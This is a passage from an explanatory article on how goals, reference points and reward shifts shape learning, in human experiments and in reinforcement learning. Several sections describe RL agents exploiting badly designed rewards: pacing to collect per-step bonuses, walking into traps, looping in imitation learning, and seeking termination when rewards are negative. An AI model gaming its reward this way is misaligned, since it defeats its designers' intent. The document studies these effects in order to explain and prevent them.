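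Money is also hard to explain with setpoints, since people who have plenty often want more. But Juechems and Summerfield point to taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. They accept that some behaviour has nothing to do with setpoints. For example, animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value.

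### Pictures that count as success

If people can choose their own goals, they should be able to turn almost any sensation into a reward. *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested this with abstract fractal images that meant nothing to the participants. Each image served as a goal once and never appeared again. Participants had to learn which choices led to the current goal image, much as they would learn which choices earned points.

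People did learn from these images, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in the circuits associated with dopamine. A familiar reward such as money could have acquired its value through years of association with food and other good things, but an image that a person has seen only once has no such history, so its value must have come from the instruction to treat it as a goal. McDougle and colleagues also found evidence that these signals may be shaped in part by areas of the prefrontal cortex involved in executive control, the ability to hold a plan in mind and direct one's attention accordingly. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, reports the same.

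People can turn goals into rewards, but they learned less well from goal images than from points. One possible reason is that they sometimes forgot or failed to recognize the goal. Later experiments tested this explanation and found another.

### Choosing the worst

In the image experiments, goals gave value to things that had none, but a goal can also conflict with the value a person already assigns to something. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) starts from the well-known finding that people choose faster when all the options are attractive. Researchers had usually attributed this to the prospect of reward, but they had nearly always asked people to choose the option they liked best, so the attractive options were also the ones that fitted the task.

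Frömer and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing the task. Participants first rated consumer products from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them. They then saw sets of four products and chose the best of each set in one block of trials and the worst in another. Two studies had 30 participants each, and participants in the second did the task in a brain scanner.

People chose faster from sets of more attractive products when picking the best one, but slower when picking the worst. The slope relating response time to the set's average rating was −0.33 when people chose the best product and +0.42 when they chose the worst. In the second study, the slopes were −0.39 and +0.38. Once the analysis included how well the options fitted the task, their attractiveness had no further effect on speed.

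The products in these studies were hypothetical, which might have made rewards unusually easy to ignore. Frömer and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which each participant received one of the products, depending on their choices. The result was the same, and it also held when participants only ever chose the worst product and had no earlier task to compare that task with.

The brain scan results were more mixed. Activity in regions that researchers associate with value rose with how much better the chosen product fitted the task than the others did, with no sign that it also depended on how much more attractive the product was. But the same regions also responded to the attractiveness of the whole set, whichever task people were doing. People's ratings of how much they liked a set also rose with its attractiveness, whatever the task.

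A goal can change what counts as a good answer without changing what a person likes. Someone who correctly picks the ugliest of four mugs hasn't come to want it. The signals that tracked the task may reflect gathering evidence for an answer or the pleasant feeling of being sure of it, and Frömer and colleagues allow for both.

### When 0.75 beats 2.5

Even when people are trying to earn as much as possible, the same payment can be worth more in one setting than in another. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol paid €1 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. Another pair had the same probabilities but paid only 10 cents. Two other pairs involved losses of the same sizes.

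Afterwards, participants chose between symbols from different pairs. They chose the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices that included it, but chose the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. They had apparently learned which symbol in each pair was better, but less about how much each one paid.

In 2021, Bavard and colleagues published a larger experiment, with 800 participants, that shows the same reversal with points. In one pair, the symbols gave 10 points with probabilities of 75% and 25%, and in another they gave 1 point with the same probabilities. When people chose between the worse 10-point symbol, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better 1-point symbol, worth 0.75, they picked the more valuable one only 42% of the time, significantly less often than chance.

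One explanation is range adaptation, which holds that people rescale each outcome to the range of outcomes available in its context:

rescaled reward = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_min and r_max are the worst and best outcomes in that context. If the outcomes are 0 and 1 point, or 0 and 10 points, the better one counts as 1 and the worse one as 0. The rule also makes a loss context look like a gain context. If the outcomes are −1 and 0, avoiding the loss gets a rescaled reward of 1.

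Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that people instead give themselves a bonus for reaching their goal, which they take to be choosing the best available option:

reward = ω · b + (1 − ω) · r

Molinaro and Collins set the bonus b to the largest payment in the task (10 points here) if the person achieved the best available outcome, and to 0 otherwise. The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the bonus counts compared with the payment r. On average, the participants' choices implied an ω of 0.56. The table applies both formulas to the two symbols.

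| Symbol | Average payment | Average after rescaling | Average with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.53 |
| 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Both formulas predict a preference for the less valuable symbol. With the bonus formula, this happens whenever ω is above about 0.26. A person with a lower ω would choose correctly, so the same formula allows for differences between people.

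If people only rescaled rewards, they would learn equally well whether the stakes were 1 point or 10. They did slightly better with 10, choosing the better symbol 71% of the time versus 67%. The bonus formula predicts some advantage for higher stakes because part of the reward still depends on the number of points won. In their earlier study, Bavard and colleagues also found that a mixture of relative and absolute rewards fitted best. For that experiment, their mixture is mathematically the same as the bonus formula, although they derived it from rescaling.

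More feedback during learning can make the later mistakes worse. Some participants in the 800-person experiment also saw how many points the symbol they rejected would have earned. Their average ω was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for those who saw only their own outcomes. Molinaro and Collins suggest that the extra information made it easier to tell whether a choice had been the best one, so people relied more on whether it was the best and less on the number of points.

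### Rescaling or a bonus?

Molinaro and Collins fitted both formulas, and in most cases other models too, to several datasets. The table shows the estimated share of participants whom each formula described best. The last column gives the probability that the leading formula was the most common in the population.

| Experiment | People | Bonus | Rescaling | Probability for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
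| 1 or 10 points | 800 | 34% | 19% | about 100% |
| 10 cents or €1, gains and losses | 60 | 45% | 52% | 70% |
| Wins and losses, two levels of reliability | 75 | 50% | 39% | 84% |
| New experiment with 14, 50 or 86 points | 50 | 83% | 9% | about 100% |

The first three rows are mostly inconclusive. Rescaling fits best in one of them, and in the largest experiment some other model fits nearly half of the participants better. The third experiment, by Gold and colleagues, included 47 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. When participants chose between a symbol that usually avoided a loss and one that occasionally won, they picked the winning symbol only 40% of the time, although it gained money on average and the other lost money.

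The two formulas are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, because both give the best outcome the full score. They differ when there is also a middle outcome. For example, if the options are worth 14, 50 and 86 points, rescaling puts 50 halfway between the other two, but 50 counts as a failure under the bonus whenever 86 is available.

Molinaro and Collins built their new experiment around this difference. Participants learned about two sets of three symbols, which gave an average of 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. They saw each full set 20 times. The 50-point symbol in the first set also appeared 20 times with only the 14-point symbol, and the one in the second set appeared 20 times with only the 86-point symbol. The first set's 50-point symbol was therefore the best option in half of its 40 appearances, while the second set's never was. Both symbols gave the same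 average number of points and belonged to sets with the same range.

When participants later chose between the two 50-point symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. On average, they estimated that the first gave 56 points and the second 39. The pattern appeared again in a new sample of 55 people. Rescaling predicts almost no preference if participants treat each set of three as one context.

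But they may not have done so. If someone judges each pair separately, 50 points is the top of the range next to 14 and the bottom of the range next to 86, so rescaling predicts the same preference as the bonus. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule this out with a third group of 50 people, for whom the unavailable symbol and its payment stayed on the screen. The preference remained, which weakens the objection, though participants could still have ignored a symbol they weren't allowed to choose.

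People might also value an option by its usual rank among the alternatives. Hayes and Wedell proposed a model of this kind, which could favour the first symbol too, and Molinaro and Collins leave the comparison to future work. Participants were also not asked what their goals were. The experiment is good evidence that being the best available option adds to an outcome's worth, but weaker evidence that this happens because people are pursuing a goal. An all-or-nothing bonus would, however, fit well with the jump in satisfaction that marathon runners reported at their target time.

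### Many goals, one rule

None of this explains why people learn less well from goal images than from points. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) suggest that the cause is working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is currently using. A learner who has to remember what counts as success has less of it left for learning how to succeed. With practice, she may replace a list of goals with a simple rule, such as "purple is good", and move it to long-term memory. Molinaro and Collins call this compressing the reward function.

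Their first experiment analysed data from 54 students, who had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned +1 and an incorrect one +0. In other blocks, each trial began with two fractal images, one marked as the goal and the other as the nongoal. A picture then appeared, the student pressed a key, and a correct response always produced the goal image. The student then had to press another key to "collect" the goal image, or do nothing if the nongoal image appeared.

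The blocks with fractal images used one to four different pairs. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of pairs increased, even though only one pair mattered on any trial and the students had just seen which image was the goal. Even with a single pair, accuracy was between 3 and 10 percentage points lower than with points.

The students kept track of the goal. They collected goal images as well as they collected points, and extra pairs had no detectable effect on this. Only their learning from the feedback suffered. Still, similar images might have interfered with one another in memory, and more images would mean more interference.

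The second experiment, with 51 students, kept the number of goals constant. The images were now simple figures with one of two shapes, one of two colours, and either a full or an empty interior, which makes eight figures in all. Four of them were goals. The blocks differed in how easily a student could describe the four:

- In a compressible block, one feature was enough. For example, every full figure was a goal and every empty one was not.
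- In an incompressible block, all three features mattered. The goals might be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Someone who knew only that a figure was full and orange still couldn't tell whether it was a goal.

Students learned the correct keys better in the compressible blocks, by 3 to 13 percentage points, though nobody had told them to look for a rule. Each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, so familiarity with the figures can't explain the difference.

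A simpler explanation is that students misread the feedback more often in the incompressible blocks, where they did make more mistakes when collecting goals. But the advantage of compressible blocks remained after Molinaro and Collins controlled for whether a student had made such a mistake the last time the same picture appeared. This control misses students who were unsure about a figure but guessed correctly, because it only detects misreadings that led to a wrong key press.

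The average time students took to collect a goal also fell, from 422 milliseconds in the first set of blocks to 316 in the second, which reused the same figures. It fell more when the goals were compressible. Across both experiments, students who were especially quick to collect rewards in one kind of block also tended to learn better in it. The time they took to choose a key had little or no such relationship with learning.

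Molinaro and Collins then fitted learning models like those in the corridor, in which the learning rate is the fraction of each prediction error that is added to an estimate. The models explained the students' choices better when the learning rate depended on how quickly a student collected rewards than when the randomness of the choices did. This suggests that having to remember goals affects how much people learn from an outcome more than how they choose afterwards.

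Four further experiments tested other parts of the explanation. When the goal images changed on every trial, students recognized them very well but still learned less than from points, which is evidence against the idea that they forgot the goal. When the images stayed the same throughout, students eventually learned about as efficiently as with points, and they came to like the goal images more than the others. Showing goals more often within a block did not improve learning when there were too many goals to remember. Learning suffered when the same image was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others, even when the number of images and how often they appeared were held constant.

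The evidence for compression is still indirect, because the models use the speed of collecting rewards as a stand-in for it. They don't describe how a person gets from a list of examples to a rule, or how the rule reaches long-term memory. Molinaro and Collins also acknowledge that faster responses could be a result of learning rather than a cause, since a participant who has learned the correct key expects the goal image and can react to it sooner. All the participants were university students pursuing simple goals that someone else had set.

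The experiments also don't show what happens when a rule leaves out something important. Molinaro and Collins relate their results to value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for people's tendency to let a simple measure replace the richer values it was supposed to represent. A compressed rule only has to separate the successes a person has seen so far from the failures. If the successes were all full purple figures and the failures all empty yellow ones, "full" and "purple" would work equally well as rules, but an empty purple figure would count as a success only under "purple".

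## When moving the zero point changes behaviour

Calling an outcome a loss changes how people feel about it, and often what they do. An ordinary reinforcement learner only compares returns, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change its choices. Moving the zero point therefore has no effect in a task that never ends, provided the learner's values are exact. It can change behaviour when the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts, when its values are only estimates, or when its designer replaces plain sums of rewards with something like the prospect theory curve.

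### Two conventions that agree

Take the version of the corridor in which the agent can stay in cell 5 and collect a reward of 1 at every step. Cells 1 to 5 are then worth 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Now add a constant c to every reward. Each value changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With c = −1 and γ = 0.9 that is −10, so the values become −3.439, −2.71, −1.9, −1 and 0. These match the bottom row of the first corridor table, where the agent received a reward of −1 per step and the episode ended in cell 5, because ending an episode is mathematically the same as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever.

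If only the goal ends the episode and it lies d steps away, a reward of −1 per step gives

V = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)) = (γ^d − 1) / (1 − γ)

If the goal is d steps away, a reward of 1 on arrival gives a return of γ^d. A reward of −1 per step until arrival and 0 afterwards gives (γ^d − 1)/(1 − γ), which increases with γ^d, so the two conventions rank all policies alike. They still agree when the number of steps T is random, because the expected returns are then E[γᵀ] and (E[γᵀ] − 1)/(1 − γ). Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, can therefore analyse learning with rewards of −1 and 0 although many benchmarks score success as 1 and failure as 0.

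This agreement requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, a reward of 1 on arrival gives the same return to every policy that eventually arrives, however slowly, while −1 per step gives a return of minus the number of steps. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the undiscounted step penalty for this reason among others. The undiscounted penalty also removes the risk-seeking caused by discounting that was described earlier.

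### A trap next door

Suppose the goal is ten steps away, a trap is one step away, and entering either ends the episode.

| Destination | Reward of 1 at the goal | −1 per step until the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ten steps away | 0.349 | −6.51 |
| Trap, one step away | 0 | −1 |

The agent walks to the goal when it is rewarded for arriving. If it is instead penalised for each step, it walks into the trap, because ending the episode there gives it the smallest total penalty.

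Adding c to every reward in an episode of T steps adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return. In an unending task, T is infinite for every policy, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, T is the time the agent takes to succeed, which the designer wants to penalize. If the episode can also end in a trap, a small T can mean either quick success or quick failure.

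The designer can fix this by giving the trap the value of never reaching the goal, which is −1/(1 − γ) = −10. Entering the trap then gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, which is worse than any route to the goal. In this example a penalty of 6.2 would also work, but a more distant goal would need a larger one.

A positive constant has the opposite effect. Suppose we add c to every reward in the original corridor, where reaching cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in cell 4 gets a return of 1 + c by stepping into cell 5, or 10c by pacing up and down forever. Pacing is better when c exceeds 1/9, so even a bonus of 0.12 per step keeps the agent out of the goal for good.

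*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar reversal for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and shows that this is equivalent to a state with a reward of 0 for ever. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from these rewards, making them negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Death counts as 0 because there are no further rewards to add up, not because anyone chose that value.

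The value of an ending also depends on whether anything comes after it. In standard tests with simulated walking robots, a fall ends the episode and no later reward counts. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) changed this so that a robot that falls receives a penalty of 10, returns to a starting position and carries on. Robots trained this way earned more reward in the continuing task than robots trained in separate episodes. They chose more rewarding actions and fell more often. Increasing the penalty reduced the number of falls and, in some cases, also increased the robots' overall reward.

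### Imitators that learn from the sign

The clearest experiments on this bias come from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a designer's rewards. A classifier estimates D, the probability that an action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent then receives a reward that rises with D, commonly −log(1 − D) or log D. The first is never negative, while the second is never positive.

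*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. An expert walks from A to B and from B to the goal. An agent walks from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The step from A to B makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the classifier gives it D = 1/2. The last step makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so it gets 2/3, and the step back gets 0. With the positive formula, the rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so even with a perfect classifier the agent gets a higher return by not imitating the expert.

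*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that a better classifier doesn't help. Suppose every expert action gives a reward of R and every other action gives zero. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive R, or it can alternate wrong and right actions forever for a return of γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Looping gives the higher return whenever γ is above 0.618, and designers typically use values close to 1.

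Kostrikov and colleagues also removed the imitation by replacing the classifier with one that gives D = 0.5 for everything, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any expert data, and did better than an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that an imitation method works. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations and a trained classifier.

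To fix this, they treat whatever follows the end of an episode as one more state and let the classifier learn its reward, instead of leaving it at 0. With this change the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. But using the same learned reward for every ending doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones. Jena and colleagues tested this on five grid tasks, three of which can end in failure. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

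| Reward | Reach the goal | Fetch a key, then reach the goal | Open the red door out of four | Open the red door, then the blue | Reach the goal past lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Always negative, untrained classifier | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward after the end | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

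Agents whose rewards were always positive wandered until time ran out. Agents whose rewards were always negative did well where success was the only way to finish, and an untrained classifier was enough for the simplest task. In the red-door task, any door ends the episode, so an agent that learns only to finish opens the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative otherwise.

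Each figure comes from 60 test episodes, so the gap between 93% and 97% is two episodes, and the evidence for mixed signs comes mainly from the last two columns. Mixed signs don't guarantee good behaviour either. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a classifier easily recognizes an untrained agent, so rewards under this formula are mostly negative at first, and agents commonly learn to end episodes early.

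The bias can also differ between implementations of the same method. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert on the +1 task but did worse than random on the −1 task. The third succeeded on the −1 task and failed on the +1 task.

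### Paying for progress without changing the best policy

Designers often want to add rewards because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may never find it. Rewarding progress is the obvious solution, but it can go wrong in the same way as a bonus for staying alive. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

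Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ(s), called a potential, that gives each state a number. For every step from s to s′, add the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and set Φ to 0 once an episode has ended. Then every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. This is potential-based shaping.

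The proof is a telescoping sum. Along any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a final term. If the episode ends after n steps, the final term is γⁿ times the potential of the end state, which is 0 by assumption. If the episode never ends, the final term approaches 0, provided the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. So shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. This is true of every possible run, so it is also true of the average return when outcomes are random. A nearly optimal policy therefore also stays nearly optimal, by the same margin.

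Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to cell 5. Walking from cell 1 to cell 5 then gives shaping rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1 gives −0.6. The table compares this with a naive bonus of 1 for every step to the right.

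| Behaviour from cell 1 | Return for arriving | From the naive bonus | From the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to cell 5 | 0.656 | 3.439 | 4 |
| Goes back once from cell 2, then walks to cell 5 | 0.531 | 3.786 | 4 |
| Paces between cells 1 and 2 for ever | 0 | 5.263 | 4 |

With the naive bonus, a single detour raises the total, and pacing forever gives the highest total of the three behaviours. The potential adds 4 whatever the agent does, so the return for arriving determines which behaviour is best. The potential may depend on the goal, but both must stay fixed throughout the run for the terms to cancel.

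The theorem also explains the trap. A constant potential of 10 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on ordinary steps, and of −10 when the episode ends, because the potential must drop to 0 there. If the reward for reaching the goal was originally 10, it is now 0, and the reward for entering the trap is −10. A designer who subtracts 1 per step but leaves the trap's reward at 0 has omitted the −10 adjustment that the transformation needs to preserve the optimal behaviour.

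Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward nearly has this form, with minus the animal's drive as the potential. But it lacks the factor γ, so the terms don't fully cancel, and the discounted sum of rewards still depends on the path the animal takes.

The theorem does not guarantee that rewards for progress help. On reaching tasks with simulated and industrial robot arms, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards* found that agents trained with only a reward of −1 per step outperformed agents trained with guiding rewards, even when performance was measured by the guiding rewards. *Quasipseudometric value functions with dense rewards*, however, conjectures that frequent rewards never slow learning if they satisfy a condition needed for the triangle inequality. It reports that in 12 standard environments such rewards either reduced the amount of data needed or left it unchanged.

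Zhang's method for learning from recorded data adds a reward at intermediate states that a separate value function estimates to be closer to the goal. On average, it performed better than the same learner without the added reward. The theorem doesn't cover this method because it has no matching penalty for losing progress, so the support for it is experimental.

### Starting values and exploration

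A learner with unlimited experience and a table of values ends up with the same policy after a harmless shift, but it can get there very differently. Suppose the corridor task never ends, all the agent's estimates start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. In cell 1, it happens to try stepping left first and hits the wall. If every reward includes a constant −1, the estimate for stepping left drops to −0.5, so the agent tries stepping right next. If every reward includes a constant +1, the estimate rises to 0.5, so the agent keeps hitting the wall forever and never finds the best policy, which is the same in both cases.

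*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a general version of this. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its action values. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections to those values. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between action values, as in almost all standard methods. Shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. A constant shift of b is the case where Φ is −b/(1 − γ) in every state, so with γ = 0.9, a shift of −1 has the same effect as adding 10 to every initial estimate.

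This effect can be enormous. Wiewiora cites earlier work on agents that must reach a goal region. If their estimates start too low, they may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic worlds, estimates that start too high keep this time polynomial.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extend the idea to neural networks. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, a negative shift made ordinary Q-learning faster than a method that adds a reward for visiting rarely seen states. A positive shift was better for learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the agent can't test its estimates and benefits from being cautious about actions missing from the data.

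Sun and colleagues found that a popular curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, surprisingly made a standard value-learning agent explore worse. At the start every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts as a positive constant and makes untried actions look poor by comparison. Exploration improved when they subtracted a constant to keep the bonus negative, but they have no theory of how large the shift should be. Some of their recordings come from Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, so a positive shift there may have worked partly as a reward for staying upright.

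A shift can also hurt learning by making the values large. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states in which one of the three steps pays 3. At γ = 0.99 the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent needs only the differences between these values, but they are about 1% or 2%, and an approximate learner may lose them in its errors. If the agent subtracts the average reward of 1 from every reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

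They tested this on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers, adding constants between −8 and 8 to all rewards. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant, but the constant made no difference when rewards were centred. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern with five widely used deep learning algorithms on larger tasks.

Centring is for tasks without episodes. Naik and colleagues point out that if an agent pays 1 per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, and all policies tie. (The baselines used in training from feedback are a different device, which leaves the task's rewards alone.)

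### When the return itself is curved

Some designers want the zero to matter. An agent that manages a person's money or pain treatment might need to treat gains and losses as that person does. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximize the following score of the total reward X collected in an episode:

C(X) = ∫ w₊(P(u₊(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w₋(P(u₋(X) > z)) dz

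Both integrals run over z from 0 upwards. The function u₊ scores how far X lies above a reference point x₀, and u₋ scores how far it falls below. The scoring can use, for example, the exponent of 0.88 and the loss weight of 2.25 from prospect theory. The functions w₊ and w₋ distort probabilities, typically by making rare outcomes count for more than they should. If they leave probabilities unchanged, each integral is an ordinary average, and C(X) is the average prospect theory score of the episode.

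Adding a constant to the total reward now has the same effect as lowering x₀ by that amount. In the earlier choice between 10 points for sure and a coin flip for 20 or nothing, this reversed the decision.

Judging rewards as gains or losses relative to a goal means giving up the simple Bellman equation, which assumes that rewards already collected don't affect what to do next. Suppose a player has a goal of 20 points over two rounds. In the first round, a coin flip gives the player 0 or 20 points. In the second, the player chooses between a sure 10 points and another flip for 0 or 20. If the player already has 20 points, everything in the second round is a gain, and the sure 10 is better. If the player has none, the coin flip is better because only it can reach the goal. The second round is identical in both cases, but no single value for "being in round two" can produce both decisions.

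Lepel and Barakat show that a policy that knows only the state, the time and the total reward so far can do as well as one that remembers the whole history. But because probabilities are distorted, the best policy may have to choose at random, however much it remembers.

An exaggerated distortion shows why. Let w₊(p) be the square root of p, take x₀ = 0, and score each point of gain as 1. A sure 10 points then scores 10, and so does a one-in-four chance of 20 points with nothing otherwise, because 20 × √0.25 = 10. An agent that tosses a coin between the two has a 62.5% chance of at least 10 points and a 12.5% chance of 20. Its score is 10 × √0.625 + 10 × √0.125, or about 11.4. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't gain by tossing a coin, because its score for the mixture would be the average of the two. With the distortion, the worth of one branch depends on how likely the others are, so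 the agent can't work backwards and settle each decision separately.

Lepel and Barakat therefore adjust the policy directly. Their algorithm runs many episodes, transforms the total reward of each, and makes the actions in that episode more or less likely according to the result. The transformed value depends on how the episode's total compares with those of other episodes. They prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best policy. They also assume that the reference point and the curves are known, and do not address how a designer would learn them from a person.

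### Caution near a cliff

Behaviour that looks like prospect theory can arise without the theory's value curve, reference point or distorted probabilities. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that simply maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards. The agent holds a stock S, such as money or energy, and each reward is the change in S. If S falls to 0 or below, the agent enters a catastrophic state it can never leave.

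In one growing environment, a safe action adds 1 to the stock. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes 30, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent that considered only the next reward would always take the risky action, but the best long-run policy is to take the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would ruin the agent, and the risky action further away.

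In a shrinking environment, the safe action removes 16 from the stock. The risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise removes 50, for an average change of −18. The best policy now gambles in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, even though gambling loses more on average. With a stock of 10, the safe action leads to ruin at once, while the gamble has a 40% chance of postponing it. Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect. The small bird that needs 10 units of energy to survive a cold night faces much the same choice.

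Chen also measures how much a loss hurts this agent compared with a gain:

λ*(S) = [V(S) − V(S after a loss)] / [V(S after a win) − V(S)]

In growing environments where losses are at least as large as wins, the ratio settles above 1 as S grows. When the two are equal, it settles at 1/z, where z is the solution between 0 and 1 of

β[pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1

Here p is the probability of winning and β is the discount factor. For p = 0.65 and β = 0.95, z is 0.467. Far from the catastrophe, V lies slightly below a ceiling, and a win multiplies the gap by z. If the gap is 1, a win reduces it to 0.467, an improvement of 0.533, and a loss widens it to 2.14, a deterioration of 1.14. A loss therefore changes V 2.14 times as much as a win, although wins and losses have the same size. This ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but it would be 1.55 with a winning probability of 0.55 and 4.34 with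 0.8.

The ratio happens to be close to 2.25 because of the probability chosen, and Chen warns against reading it as an estimate of the psychological loss weight. Far from the catastrophe, V is almost flat, so both differences are tiny and the agent takes the gamble every time, even though the ratio is above 2. The reversal of risk attitudes is a more robust finding. It appeared across the 495 versions of the problem that Chen solved, and an agent that learned by trial and error without knowing the probabilities also showed it. However, this reversal is between a growing world and a shrinking one, whereas in prospect theory it occurs within one world, on either side of a reference point.

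The shrinking case also depends on where the zero lies. Chen sets the value of the catastrophe at −100,000. With a stock of 10, the safe action is then worth about −95,000 and the gamble at least −90,000, so the agent gambles. If the catastrophe were worth 0, the safe action would be worth −16 and the gamble less than −18, because each further step in this world brings a negative reward on average. The same agent would then choose the safe action. It gambles because the ending is so bad, whereas the agent in the earlier case walked into the trap because the ending wasn't bad enough to deter it.

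### Reading preferences from behaviour

This limits what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, an observer can't tell from those policies whether shaping took place. An agent that walks straight to cell 5 may receive a reward only on arrival, or it may also receive one for every step of progress and a penalty for every step back. An observer can't determine which by making more observations of the same corridor.

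The zero point is just as hard to see in an unending task. It affects behaviour only when the agent can change how long the task lasts. In one of the tasks built by Freire and colleagues, an observer can tell the sign of the agent's rewards by whether it keeps going or stops, at least if the observer knows what the agent expects after the end. Early behaviour can also mislead, since an agent that tries everything once may like novelty or may just have started with estimates that were too high.

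Loss aversion is easier to separate from a nearby catastrophe, because they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Someone who follows the standard prospect theory formula, with their current stock as the reference point, would score Chen's growing gamble at about −5.1 and the safe action at 1, and so would refuse the gamble at any level of wealth. Chen's agent refuses it only within 30 units of ruin. An observer who had seen both only near ruin would call them equally loss averse and wrongly predict that Chen's agent would keep refusing once it was rich.

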